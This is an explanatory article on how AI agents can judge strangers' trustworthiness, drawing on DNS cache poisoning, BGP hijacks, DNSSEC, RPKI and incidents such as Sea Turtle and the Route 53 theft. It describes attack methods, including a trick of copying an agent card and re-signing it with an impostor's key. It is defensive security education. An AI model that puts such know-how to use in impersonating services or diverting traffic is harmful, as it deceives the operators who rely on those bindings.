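# What DNS poisoning, BGP hijacks and Sybil attacks teach about trust among AI agents

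## What an agent must know before it deals with a stranger

An AI agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that acts for someone by calling services, spending money or giving work to other agents. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. In an open ecosystem, agents of unrelated operators may meet without a prior arrangement or a common gatekeeper, so each operator needs some way to tell who its agent is dealing with.

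Internet engineers have dealt with related problems for decades, and three attacks illustrate most of them. In DNS poisoning, an attacker plants a false answer in the system that turns names such as example.org into network addresses. In a BGP hijack, a network announces a route to addresses that belong to someone else and so attracts their traffic. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence that depends on numbers.

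Agents that are strangers to each other still rarely meet. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study funded by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) spoke to online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Most of the agents they heard about either worked inside one organisation or served its customers under tight restrictions. Consumers' own agents, which no compliance department has to approve, had begun to use companies' services. Where no common authority governs both sides, the study's starting point is that each side should distrust the other and verify what it can.

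A count of agent cards supports the same conclusion. An agent card is a file that gives an agent's name, address, protocols and abilities, and its operator normally publishes it at a fixed path on a web domain. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, probed 22,341 hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer APIs. Of these, 20,185 answered, and only 65 providers served a card. Fifteen of the 65 used an old path that current software does not check. The probe would have missed agents behind a company login or in a closed marketplace, but the catalogue covers the firms one would expect to publish cards first.

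### What MCP and A2A settle

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) lists four things an open ecosystem of agents needs: standard protocols, a way to register and find agents, a way to vet what they offer, and governance. The protocols are the most developed of the four.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools. Tools are functions a language model can execute, such as searching a database or sending an invoice. In MCP's specification, the host is the application that contains the model, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server is an outside service that offers tools. MCP fixes the format in which a server lists its tools and a client calls them. Developers use MCP widely. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the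 MCP development kits.

MCP does not establish whether a server deserves trust. Its specification tells developers to treat a description of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, but includes no test for which servers are trusted. The base protocol also has no way to find servers. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which someone enters the server's address in the client's settings beforehand. Users can now also look up servers in a separate MCP Registry. A registry is a list in which people enter agents or tools so that others can find them.

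The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, lists four objects that the protocol standardises: the agent card; the task, which is a unit of work with an identifier and a state; the message; and the artifact, which is the task's output. The other agent is opaque to the client, which receives a card, a task number and a series of states such as "working" or "completed", but cannot see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan.

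In the guide's second part, Ghumare writes that A2A has no standard registry, leaves payment to other protocols used alongside it, and gives skills no fixed meaning. A skill on a card consists of a name, some tags and a few example requests, so a model or a home-made table has to work out whether "legal localisation" covers a sales contract. The A2A Project documentation does describe registries, as services that hold many cards and answer queries by skill, tag or provider, but it does not cover how a card gets into one.

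### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a furniture importer's purchasing agent receives a contract in French from a supplier. The agent has no tool for legal translation, so it queries a registry for agents that list French-to-English translation as a skill. The registry returns several entries, including one that points to translate.example. Discovery is learning that this agent exists and how to reach it, and selection is choosing it from the agents discovered.

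The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, debated almost exactly this case in Vienna in July 2026, when it met to consider a working group on agent discovery. In the IETF (2026) minutes, Eric Rescorla asks whether searching the whole Internet for someone who can translate French into English is a realistic requirement, and Jonathan Rosenberg wants the group to exclude Internet-wide discovery as unsolvable. The sceptics largely prevailed. The charter approved in October, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers discovery on a local network, within an organisation, and between cooperating parties that already have a trust relationship. It leaves out open-ended search, ranking, selection, managing agents' identities, and any evaluation of trust beyond a secure exchange of data. The importer's case is therefore outside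 the group's scope for now.

The agent's first technical need is a network address for translate.example. Its computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for its users and is usually run by an Internet provider, an employer or a public service. The Domain Name System (DNS) is divided into zones, each a part of the name space administered by one party, and has no master list of names. A zone's servers either hold the answer or refer the resolver to a zone further down. The resolver first asks a root server, which refers it to the servers for .example. Those refer it to the servers for translate.example, which return an address, say 192.0.2.10. The resolver then caches the answer for a period set by the zone's holder, often minutes or hours, and gives it to everyone who asks in the meantime. Caching makes DNS fast, but it also means that one forged answer in the cache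 can misdirect all the resolver's users until it expires.

Next, packets must reach 192.0.2.10. The Internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems (ASes), each a network under one administration, such as a telephone company, a university or a cloud provider. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The AS that hosts translate.example announces to its neighbours that it can deliver traffic for the address block 192.0.2.0/24, which is the 256 addresses beginning with 192.0.2. Each neighbour that passes the announcement on adds its own AS number, so a distant network receives a list of the ASes along the path. When a router has announcements for two overlapping blocks, it follows the one for the smaller block. When the blocks are identical, it usually chooses by the network owner's commercial preferences, and then by the length of the path. BGP itself does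 not check whether the AS at the start of the path has any right to the block.

The agent must then use a digital signature to check that the machine that replies belongs to translate.example. The signer has two mathematically related keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. A calculation on a message *m* with the private key produces a signature *s*. Anyone with the public key can run a second calculation on *m* and *s*, which succeeds only if the private key produced *s* and nobody has altered *m* since. This ties the message to a key but doesn't show whose key it is. The agent learns that from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a certain public key goes with a certain domain name. Browsers and agents' software carry a list of authorities that their makers accept. When the purchasing agent connects, the server presents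 its certificate and signs data unique to that connection, which proves that it holds the matching private key. Before issuing an ordinary certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain.

A DNS record ties a name to an address, and a certificate ties a name to a key. Such statements are called bindings.

The agent fetches the card over the secure connection. The card lists a provider, skills, login instructions and, in order of preference, the addresses where the translation agent accepts work. A2A does not supply ratings, so they come from elsewhere. Suppose the registry shows an average of 4.9 out of 5 from 312 raters. The purchasing agent sends the contract as a task, and the task's state changes to "working". The task may pause if the translation agent needs further authorisation. It ends as "completed", with the English text as its artifact. The purchasing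 agent pays through a separate payment protocol.

### Five questions

The importer has relied on an answer to each of these questions, whether or not anyone asked them:

1. Is the binding of the name to an address and a key genuine?
2. Does traffic for that address reach it?
3. Are the raters distinct parties?
4. Is the agent competent and honest?
5. Who answers for it?

They are separate, and a sound answer to one can sit beside a bad answer to any other.

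The MCP Registry checks that a publisher controls a domain, but not that the publisher is trustworthy. According to the Model Context Protocol instructions, anyone publishing a server under a name derived from a domain places a public key in the domain's DNS records or on its website and signs with the private key. Only someone who controls the domain should be able to pass this check, but a person who bought a domain yesterday can pass as easily as a bank. The registry also does not inspect the code. The Model Context Protocol overview of the registry leaves security scanning to the services that host the software and the marketplaces that reuse the list. The registry's maintainers can manually remove a malicious entry once they know of it. Signed agent cards have the same limit. Ghumare notes that a signature protects the card from alteration, but the client must still decide whether to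 delegate work to the organisation behind the key. One known trick is to copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address for sending work. An impostor can sign the copy with their own key, and the signature will pass the client's check unless the client knows which key to expect.

If a resolver's cache holds a forged address for translate.example, correct routing will carry the importer's packets to the attacker's machine. A false BGP announcement can also divert the traffic when the DNS answer is genuine. In both cases the certificate check should make the connection fail, so the importer loses a translation but not its contract. This protection works only as long as the attacker cannot also get a certificate for translate.example.

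Proof that all 312 raters are real firms with no ties to one another or to the seller would rule out one way of faking the score, but it would not make them good judges of a translation. Most people who pay for translation from French cannot read French. They can judge the price, the speed and whether the English reads well, but they would give five stars to a fluent translation that reversed the meaning of a liability clause. Reid and colleagues count law among the fields where agents struggle most, because checking the work takes a qualified practitioner.

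Suppose the translation agent is excellent and keeps its clients' documents confidential, but on its five-hundredth job it drops a "not" and the importer loses the value of a shipment. The importer needs to know whom to sue. The card has a field for the provider's name and website, but whoever publishes the card fills it in, so the details may be false. The threat of dismissal and liability restrains human workers, but not software whose identity may last only an afternoon, so Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be answerable for every agent.

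An answerable operator may still sell bad work. Translate.example could belong to a registered, insured company that uses a weak model and has a few hundred invented reviews. The company may also have passed the contract to a cheaper agent. Because A2A hides how the other agent works, the importer cannot tell whether this happened from seeing the task move from "working" to "completed". If it did, all five questions apply again to an agent whose name the importer has never seen.

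## Genuine names: DNS poisoning and DNSSEC

In the importer's case, the resolver returned 192.0.2.10 for translate.example. That binding of name to address is authentic if the party who controls the name published it and nobody has altered it since. Authenticity is separate from secrecy and honesty. Strangers on the path may be able to read an authentic answer, and a resolver with a forged address in its cache can deliver that address over an encrypted connection. A fraudster can create an authentic binding by registering translate.example and publishing an address for it.

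Engineers built DNS in the 1980s without authentication, as Qrator Labs' *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026) points out. For a long time, resolvers could check only whether a reply matched the query they had sent, and attackers learned to forge matching replies.

### The race to answer first

To look up translate.example, a resolver sends a query to the zone's server. The query usually travels over UDP, a protocol that sends single packets without first setting up a connection. Any machine whose network lets it falsify source addresses can therefore send a packet that appears to come from the server. To match replies to queries, the resolver puts a 16-bit transaction number, which has 65,536 possible values, in each query, and the server copies it into the reply. The resolver accepts the first reply that repeats the question, has the right transaction number, and comes from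 the right address to the right port. A port is another 16-bit number that identifies which program on a computer should receive a packet.

An attacker who cannot see the resolver's query has to guess the details that a reply must match. They make the resolver look up translate.example, perhaps by luring one of its users to a web page that contains the name, and immediately flood it with forged replies, each with a different transaction number. A matching forgery must arrive before the genuine reply, which often takes a few dozen milliseconds. Before 2008 many resolvers sent all their queries from the same port, so the attacker only had to guess the transaction number.

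Suppose 100 forged replies arrive before the genuine one. The attacker's chance of winning that race is 100/65,536, or about 0.15%. The chance of losing *n* races in a row is (1 − 100/65,536)^*n*, which falls to one half at about *n* = 454. Caching used to make this risk tolerable, because when the attacker lost, the resolver stored the genuine answer and did not ask again until it expired. If the zone's holder had set answers to expire after a day, 454 races would take about fifteen months.

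In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker queried the resolver for names that nobody had used, such as x1.translate.example and then x2.translate.example, instead of translate.example. None of them was in the cache, so every query started a new race at once. Forging the address of x1.translate.example alone gained the attacker nothing, but a DNS reply can also refer the resolver to another server. Kaminsky's forged replies named ns.translate.example as the server for the whole of translate.example and gave an address that belonged to the attacker. Resolvers already rejected records about unrelated zones, but they accepted this one because it concerned the zone they had queried. Once the attacker won a race, the resolver sent all its queries about translate.example to the attacker. At ten races a second, the attacker had an even chance of winning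 at least one within 45 seconds.

Software makers prepared a joint fix in secret and released it in July 2008. Resolvers began to send each query from a randomly chosen port, so that a forged reply had to match both the port and the transaction number. With 64,512 possible ports, there are about 4.2 billion combinations. An attacker who sends 100 forged replies per race needs about 29 million races for an even chance of success, or 34 days of continuous flooding at ten races a second. Some resolvers also randomly vary the capital letters in the query, as in tRanSlatE.exAmple, and check that the reply has the same pattern. Each letter doubles the number of combinations. A correct guess still works, because the resolver cannot recognise it as a forgery.

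### Finding the port without guessing

An attacker faces 4.2 billion combinations only if the port and the transaction number must be guessed together. An attacker who can find the port first needs at most 64,512 tries for the port and 65,536 for the transaction number, about 130,000 in all. Keyu Man and colleagues showed how to find the port separately in *DNS Cache Poisoning Attack Reloaded* (2020), and named the attack SAD DNS.

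The attack used a limit on error messages. When a packet reaches a closed port, a computer normally sends an error back. Linux limited these errors to 1,000 a second and 50 in one burst, counted across all recipients. The attacker sent packets to 50 of the resolver's ports, with the genuine DNS server's address forged as the sender, and then sent one more packet from their own address to a port they knew was closed. If all 50 ports were closed, their errors had used up the limit and the attacker received nothing. If one was open, the resolver could still send one more error, and the attacker received it. They could then split the group to find the open port.

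This tests about 1,000 ports a second, so a full search takes roughly a minute. To keep the genuine server from answering during that time, Man and colleagues flooded it with queries that appeared to come from the resolver, until the server reached its own limit on replies. They estimated that 34% of the Internet's open resolvers were vulnerable. Linux developers responded by varying the error limit at random, so that the attacker could no longer infer anything from one missing error.

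Port randomisation also fails if the random numbers are predictable. In October 2025 the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC) disclosed such a weakness in BIND, the resolver program it maintains. According to ISC's *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025), an attacker could in some circumstances predict both the port and the transaction number BIND would use. An attacker who predicts both correctly may need only one forged reply.

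On the same day, ISC's *Cache poisoning attacks with unsolicited RRs* (2025) described a separate error: BIND was too lenient about which records it accepted from an answer, so an attacker could insert forged ones into the cache. The two advisories mattered because BIND is the most widely used program of its kind (Goodin, 2025, *Cache poisoning vulnerabilities found in 2 DNS resolving apps*). ISC knew of no attacks that used either flaw. A week later, however, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned in an update to *ISC BIND security advisory (AV25-693)* (2025) that working demonstration code for the record-acceptance flaw was public. In September 2026, ISC fixed another 14 flaws in BIND, and cache poisoning was again among the possible results (Arghire, 2026, *ISC Patches 14 Vulnerabilities in BIND 9 Security Update*).

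Even in a resolver without such flaws, this kind of defence doesn't work against an attacker who can read the queries, because that attacker has nothing to guess. The owner of a Wi-Fi network may be able to read them. The thieves who diverted traffic for Amazon's Route 53 DNS service in 2018 could too, and they answered the queries themselves.

### The chain from the root key to a record

DNSSEC is a set of extensions to DNS that lets a resolver check a signature on the record itself, regardless of which machine sent the packet or whether an attacker could read the query. The holder of translate.example signs the zone's records with a private key and publishes the public key in the zone. An attacker can also publish a key, so the resolver uses information from the parent zone to decide whether to accept this one.

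Zones commonly have two pairs of keys. The zone-signing key signs ordinary records, and the key-signing key signs the list of the zone's public keys. The parent zone publishes a delegation signer (DS) record, which contains a hash of the child zone's key-signing key. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can feasibly find a different key with the same one. A resolver with an empty cache checks translate.example as follows:

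1. It starts with a copy of the root zone's public key-signing key, which usually came with its software. This copy is its trust anchor. The resolver uses it to check the signature on the root's list of keys.
2. With the root's zone-signing key, taken from that list, it checks the signature on the DS record for .example.
3. It fetches the list of keys for .example, checks that the key-signing key on it matches the hash in the DS record, and checks that this key signed the list.
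4. With the zone-signing key for .example, it checks the DS record for translate.example, and then checks the list of keys for translate.example in the same way.
5. With the zone-signing key for translate.example, it checks the signature on the record that contains 192.0.2.10. Each signature has a start date and an expiry date, and the resolver checks those too.

If a signature is wrong or has expired, the resolver returns an error instead of an address. It fails closed, meaning it refuses when it cannot complete a check, whereas a system that fails open would accept.

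Even with DNSSEC, a resolver can cache some forged replies. The parent zone does not sign its referrals to the child's servers, so Kaminsky's method could still send a resolver to the attacker's server. That server cannot sign an address record with a key that matches the DS record, so the importer's agent would get an error instead of the attacker's address. The attacker can still make the name unreachable this way.

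Resolvers treat a signed zone as unsigned if the parent zone has no DS record for it, and they accept its answers unchecked. CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* reports a scan of 158,561 .pk domains on 11 October 2026. The scan found 1,230 domains with signed records but no DS record in the parent zone, and only one domain with a complete chain of trust.

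The software that checks signatures is also complicated and can have flaws. In September 2026 the makers of Unbound, another resolver program, fixed a critical memory error in its DNSSEC code. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Unbound DNSSEC Validator Flaw Could Allow RCE* (2026), an attacker could use a malicious zone to trigger the error and possibly run code on the resolver.

The chain usually ends at the resolver. Most users' devices rely on the resolver to check signatures, as APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific region's address registry, explains. An attacker between the device and the resolver can still change the answer. An agent's operator can prevent this by running a resolver that checks signatures on the same machine as the agent, or by using an encrypted connection to one elsewhere. However, many resolvers do not check signatures at all, and many popular names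 are unsigned.

### Proof that a name does not exist

Because resolvers accept unsigned zones, an attacker might try to remove the signatures from translate.example's answers and pretend the zone was never signed. To prevent this, a resolver accepts unsigned answers only if .example supplies signed proof that it holds no DS record for the name.

It is harder to sign a reply that a name does not exist than to sign an ordinary record. A zone's holder can sign each existing record in advance, but there are far too many possible names to sign a "no such name" reply for each. If these replies were left unsigned, an attacker could make any name seem not to exist. DNSSEC therefore signs the gaps between names. Suppose the zone contains api.translate.example, mail.translate.example and www.translate.example. The holder signs an NSEC record that gives "mail" as the next name after "api" in alphabetical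 order. A resolver that looks up legal.translate.example receives this record. Since "legal" would come between "api" and "mail", the resolver can conclude that the name does not exist.

An NSEC record also lists the types of record that exist at a name, so .example can use one to prove that translate.example exists but has no DS record. To pass off a signed zone as unsigned, the attacker would have to forge that proof, which would require the private key of .example.

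However, a stranger can list the whole zone by following the gaps from one name to the next. If an operator gave each of its agents a DNS name, a competitor could count them. A later version, NSEC3, orders the names by their hashes, so a stranger sees hashes instead of names. Common names such as "billing" are still easy to find, because anyone can hash likely words and compare the results.

### Replacing the root key

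All these chains start from the root's key-signing key. If it changes, every resolver that checks signatures needs the new one. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the Internet's names and numbers, has replaced the key twice.

ICANN planned the first change of the root key for October 2017 but postponed it by a year. Some resolvers appeared not to have the new key, while others sent contradictory signals, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026). The delay gave engineers time to study the signals and contact software makers who had not added the key. The change in October 2018 caused only a few disruptions.

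Nobody had stolen the old key on either occasion. IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root zone, aims to replace the key every three years. Its *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that regular changes keep software and procedures able to adopt a new key. The replacement key spends about two years on standby in the root zone so that it can take over early if necessary.

ICANN generated the current root key in April 2024, published it in the root zone on 11 January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. Most resolvers could pick it up automatically. Under the standard procedure, a resolver adds a new root key to its trust anchors after it has seen the key in the root zone for 30 days, signed by a key it already trusts. The wait makes a stolen root key harder to exploit, because the thief would have to keep showing a resolver a false list of keys for a month, and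 a single genuine list in that time would restart the count.

Some resolvers report which root keys they trust by including the keys' numbers in queries to the root servers. In July 2026 Wessels and Arends found that over 95% of reporting resolvers had the new key, and about 3.5% still had the key from 2010, which ICANN had revoked in 2019. These percentages count resolvers rather than people, and only resolvers that report, so nobody could tell from them how many people would lose service in October.

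Few systems are known to have had problems when the root zone's key changed. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in the German newsletter Domain Brief, also reported no major disruption, but it mentioned an administrator's report that mail servers on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer find signed domains, so email had stopped moving.

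*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) traces one failure to an out-of-date list of keys in Niiranen's year-old ASUS router, which checked DNSSEC signatures itself. The router's latest firmware, from 31 August 2026, included only the old root key, although the new one had been public for more than a year and a half. The day after the root key changed, www.reddit.com still worked through the router, but the addresses that supply Reddit's images did not. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers found all of these addresses, and so did the router when Niiranen told it to skip the signature check for those queries. The router had been rejecting genuine answers. An owner who knows nothing about root keys sees only missing images and can restore them by turning DNSSEC off, which also removes the protection against forged answers.

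Domain Brief reports that ICANN plans to generate the next root key in 2027 with a different signature method, ECDSA, and to retire the current RSA key in 2029. This change will be harder because resolvers will need to support the new method as well as hold the new key.

### When an attacker takes over the account

The holder of translate.example changes the domain's name servers and DS record in the .example zone through an account with a registrar, a company that sells domain names. The registrar passes the changes to the registry that runs .example. Anyone who steals the account password can make the same changes, and the registry will sign the thief's DS record as it would sign the holder's.

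The Sea Turtle campaign exploited this arrangement. In *DNS Hijacking Abuses Trust In Core Internet Service* (2019), Talos, the security group of the network equipment maker Cisco, attributed it to state-sponsored hackers. Between January 2017 and early 2019, they compromised at least 40 organisations in 13 countries, mainly in the Middle East and North Africa. Their final targets included ministries and energy companies. To reach these targets, the hackers also broke into registrars and other companies that managed DNS records, and replaced the targets' name servers with their own. Staff who tried to log in to their email then connected to the hackers' machines, which recorded their passwords and passed the traffic on.

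At least one victim had signed its zone. It was Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that runs DNS servers for much of the world. In *A Deep Dive on the Recent Widespread DNS Hijacking Attacks* (2019), the journalist Brian Krebs reported that DNSSEC blocked nearly all of an attack on its email that January. Two travelling employees still had their passwords stolen, because their phones had to use the hotel's resolvers, which did not check signatures.

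DNSSEC can help when an attacker changes a zone's name servers but leaves the DS record alone, because the false servers do not have the matching private key. An attacker with full control of the account can replace the DS record with a hash of their own key and sign the false address themselves, which gives a valid chain from the root. They can also delete the DS record, and the registry will then sign proof that the zone is unsigned. An attacker who can log in to the company that hosts the zone's records only has to change the address, because the company's software will sign it with the genuine key. In each case, resolvers accept the false address once the old records have expired from their caches.

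A valid chain therefore proves that someone with a private key for translate.example signed the record, that the parent zone listed the matching key, and that the signature has not expired. It does not prove that the rightful holder had the key listed. Nor does it protect the importer from a dishonest translator, or from a look-alike such as translate-legal.example, which can have its own valid chain. DNSSEC signs records without encrypting them, so it does not hide which names the importer's agent looks up.

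In July 2024, attackers hijacked the domains of several cryptocurrency businesses, including Compound Finance, shortly after the registrar Squarespace had taken over about 10 million domains from Google. Krebs described the likely method in *Researchers: Weak Security Defaults Enabled Squarespace Domains Hijacks* (2024). Many customers had not yet set up their new accounts. The researchers he cited believed that a stranger could claim such an account by entering the customer's email address, because Squarespace did not check that the person owned the address. Signing DNS records would not have fixed this weakness in how Squarespace handed over accounts.

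For this reason, some registries offer a lock that blocks changes to a domain's name servers or DS record until a named person confirms the request through a separate channel, such as a telephone call. A lock can stop a thief who has the registrar password. It offers much less protection against someone inside the registry's systems. Cisco Talos reported in July 2019 that the Sea Turtle hackers had broken into the organisation that runs Greece's .gr domain.

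## The right to a route: BGP hijacks and RPKI

A genuine DNS answer gives the importer's agent the right address, 192.0.2.10. Whether the agent's packets get there depends on the routes that networks along the way have accepted from their neighbours.

A route announcement makes two claims. The first is that the AS at the end of the listed path may originate the block, which means presenting itself to the rest of the Internet as the place where those addresses are. Only the holder of the addresses can give that permission. The second is that the announcement passed through the ASes on the list. An AS can announce a block without permission and still list an accurate path, and an attacker can make up a path that ends in an authorised AS. *A Brief History of the Internet’s Biggest BGP Incidents*, from LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, separates these errors because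 they need different defences.

### Why routers follow a false route

The number after the slash in an address block is how many leading bits all its addresses share. IPv4 addresses have 32 bits, so 208.65.152.0/22 leaves 10 bits free and contains 1,024 addresses, from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255. The block 208.65.153.0/24 contains a quarter of those addresses.

In February 2008 YouTube announced a /22 block of addresses and nothing smaller inside it. All its web and DNS servers were in a single /24, a quarter of that block, according to *YouTube Hijacked* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008). Pakistan's government decided to block the site, and Pakistan Telecom apparently did so by creating a route for that /24 that discarded the traffic. The route was meant for use inside the country, but Pakistan Telecom also announced it to its provider, PCCW Global, which passed it on to networks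 worldwide.

A router elsewhere now had two routes that matched 208.65.153.238, one of YouTube's addresses. It used the /24 because that was the smaller block, even if YouTube was much closer. Traffic for 208.65.152.10, which only the /22 contains, would still have gone to YouTube.

*YouTube Hijacking* (2008), a study by RIPE NCC, the European address registry, reconstructs what followed. The false route was first announced at 18:47 UTC and spread as far as it would within two minutes. At 20:07 YouTube announced the same /24. Routers then had two routes to the same block, and some still preferred Pakistan Telecom's, for instance because its path was shorter. At 20:18 YouTube announced the two halves of the /24 as /25s, and every router that received them sent its traffic back to YouTube. PCCW withdrew the false route at 21:01, two and a quarter hours after it first appeared. Karrenberg (2008)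 wrote in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of youtube.com hijack* that the hijack had made YouTube unreachable from "most, if not all, of the Internet".

YouTube's /25s did not spread widely, because many networks discard blocks smaller than a /24 to keep their routing tables manageable. RIPE NCC found the /22 at 112 of its vantage points and the /24 at 105, but one of the /25s at only 21. This filtering gives translate.example some protection. Its block, 192.0.2.0/24, is already about as small as most networks accept, so an attacker would have to announce the same block and would attract traffic only from the networks that preferred the false path.

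An accident similar to YouTube's happened in June 2026, when the Indian carrier Rcom announced the addresses of the messaging service Telegram to enforce a national block, and the routes leaked abroad. The monitoring company Kentik (2026) found that checks on route origins, which did not exist in 2008, had helped limit the damage.

### The Route 53 theft

In April 2018 thieves deliberately used smaller blocks to try to capture traffic meant for Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Amazon announced the addresses of Route 53's servers in /23 blocks. At 11:05 UTC on 24 April, eNet, a network in Columbus, Ohio, began to announce five /24s inside those blocks. One of eNet's customers may have been the source, according to Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and crypto currencies* (2018).

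The thieves' server answered queries only for myetherwallet.com, a site for managing the cryptocurrency Ether. It gave the address of a fake site hosted in Russia, and resolvers cached that answer. Users could be sent to the fake site if their resolver had accepted the false route, even if their own network had not. Cloudflare's public resolver was affected in eleven cities, from Chicago to Manila, and worked normally everywhere else.

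No recognised authority had signed the fake site's certificate, so browsers displayed a warning, but the victims clicked past it. The hijacked routes lasted about two hours, and the thieves took about $150,000, according to Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018).

A smaller block attracts traffic only from networks that accept the announcement, and in this case several large ones did not. *What Happened?* (Siddiqui, 2018) reports that Level 3, Cogent and NTT had filters, which are lists of the blocks that each neighbour may announce. Hurricane Electric, which exchanged routes with more than 7,000 networks, passed the false routes on. The monitoring company Dyn saw them at only 15% of its vantage points.

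Such filters depend on engineers at each network keeping track of which IP addresses their neighbours hold. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) gives all networks a common set of signed records to check against.

### Signed permission to originate

Five regional registries distribute Internet addresses, and each has a root key for RPKI that it uses to certify which address blocks an organisation holds. The holder can then sign a route origin authorisation (ROA), which contains an AS number, one or more blocks, and optionally a maximum length for each block. Many holders do this through their registry's website, and the registry keeps their keys.

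*Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (Hlavacek, Shulman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the records reach routers. A network that checks routes runs a program that regularly downloads the records from all five registries and verifies the signatures, starting from the root keys. The program produces a plain list of blocks, maximum lengths and AS numbers, which the routers fetch. The routers only compare each announcement with the list, so they don't need to do any cryptography themselves.

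*BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues, 2013) defines how to compare a route with a list entry. The entry has a block of length *ℓ*, a maximum length *m* and an AS number *a*. The route is for a block of length *q*, and its path ends in the AS number *o*.

- The entry covers the route if the route's block is the same as the entry's block or lies inside it. This requires *ℓ* ≤ *q* and the same first *ℓ* bits.
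- The entry matches the route if it covers it, *q* ≤ *m*, and *o* = *a*.

A route is valid if at least one entry matches it, invalid if at least one entry covers it but none matches, and "not found" if no entry covers it. If the holder omits the maximum length, *m* equals *ℓ* and the ROA permits only the exact block.

RPKI did not exist when Pakistan Telecom's route leaked, but the YouTube case shows how RPKI's rules work. Suppose YouTube (AS36561) had signed a ROA for 208.65.152.0/22.

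| Announcement | Result if the maximum length is 22 | Result if the maximum length is 24 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube announces the /22 | Valid | Valid |
| Pakistan Telecom announces the /24 under its own AS number | Invalid | Invalid |
| YouTube announces the /24 to win its traffic back | Invalid | Valid |
| An attacker announces the /24 with YouTube's AS number at the end of the path | Invalid | Valid |
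| An attacker announces the /22 with YouTube's AS number at the end of the path | Valid | Valid |

With either setting, networks that check origins would have rejected Pakistan Telecom's route. The third and fourth rows have the same results because the check uses only the block and the last AS number, which are identical in both. A maximum length of 24 lets YouTube respond to a hijack at once, but it gives an attacker the same freedom. With a maximum length of 22, YouTube would first have to sign another ROA and wait for other networks to download it.

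Route origin validation (ROV) is a network's use of these results, and the standard lets each network decide how to act on them. Networks that enforce ROV typically drop invalid routes and accept the rest, so they fail closed when a record contradicts the route and fail open when there is no record. They can hardly reject every route without a record, since about a third of announced blocks still had no ROA in July 2026, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026).

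An invalid result is weak evidence of an attack. CableLabs' *Exploring the Hidden Causes and Security Risks of RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* (2026) summarises a study of two systems that detect hijacks. More than 80% of the invalid blocks these systems reported as hijacks were harmless mistakes. A common mistake occurs when a tenant announces a leased block but the owner has never signed a ROA for the tenant's AS.

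### False records: Orange España

On 3 January 2024 an intruder cut off much of Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile company, without announcing any routes. The intruder logged in to the company's RIPE NCC account with the password "ripeadmin", which was in a public leak of stolen credentials. The account did not require a second login step, according to *Signed but not secure* (Cartwright-Cox, 2024).

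According to APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024), the account had never created a ROA before that day. Unless another part of the Orange group had created a ROA for a route, validation therefore returned "not found", and other networks accepted the route. The intruder signed ROAs that authorised AS49581, a different network, to announce Orange's blocks. In the early afternoon these included ROAs for two /12 blocks of about a million addresses each, which contained over a thousand of Orange's routes. Each of those routes was now covered by a ROA but matched none, so it became invalid.

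Networks that enforced ROV then dropped Orange's genuine routes. Orange's routes in global tables fell from about 9,200 to 7,400, and its incoming traffic stayed low from 14:20 until about 18:00 UTC. In a blog post (benjojo, 2024), Cartwright-Cox estimated that most of Orange's nine million or more customers could not reach many websites for three to four hours. Networks that did not enforce ROV could still reach Orange, as could Amazon's cloud service, which reportedly makes an exception when dropping a route would shift a large amount of traffic. Cartwright-Cox advises against copying this exception because it could let a real hijack through.

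One of the intruder's false ROAs had no effect because the intruder had earlier signed a correct ROA for the same block, and a route needs to match only one ROA to be valid. Correct ROAs would therefore have protected Orange from someone who could only add false ones, but they would have been little use against an intruder with full control of the account, who could delete them first.

Orange's engineers regained the account that evening and signed ROAs for the large blocks under Orange's own AS number. They set the maximum length equal to the size of each block, so more than a thousand of Orange's smaller routes remained invalid, although the routes for the large blocks kept the addresses reachable. Five days later they raised the maximum length to 24. This made the smaller routes valid, but any /24 that an attacker announced inside those blocks would also be valid if the path ended with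 Orange's AS number.

### Forging the rightful origin

BGP does not protect the path in an announcement, so an attacker can forge one that passes ROV. The attacker looks up the permitted AS in the public ROA, puts it at the end of the path, and puts their own AS in front of it. Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledged this in the standard, describing ROV as a protection against misconfiguration more than as security in the strong sense.

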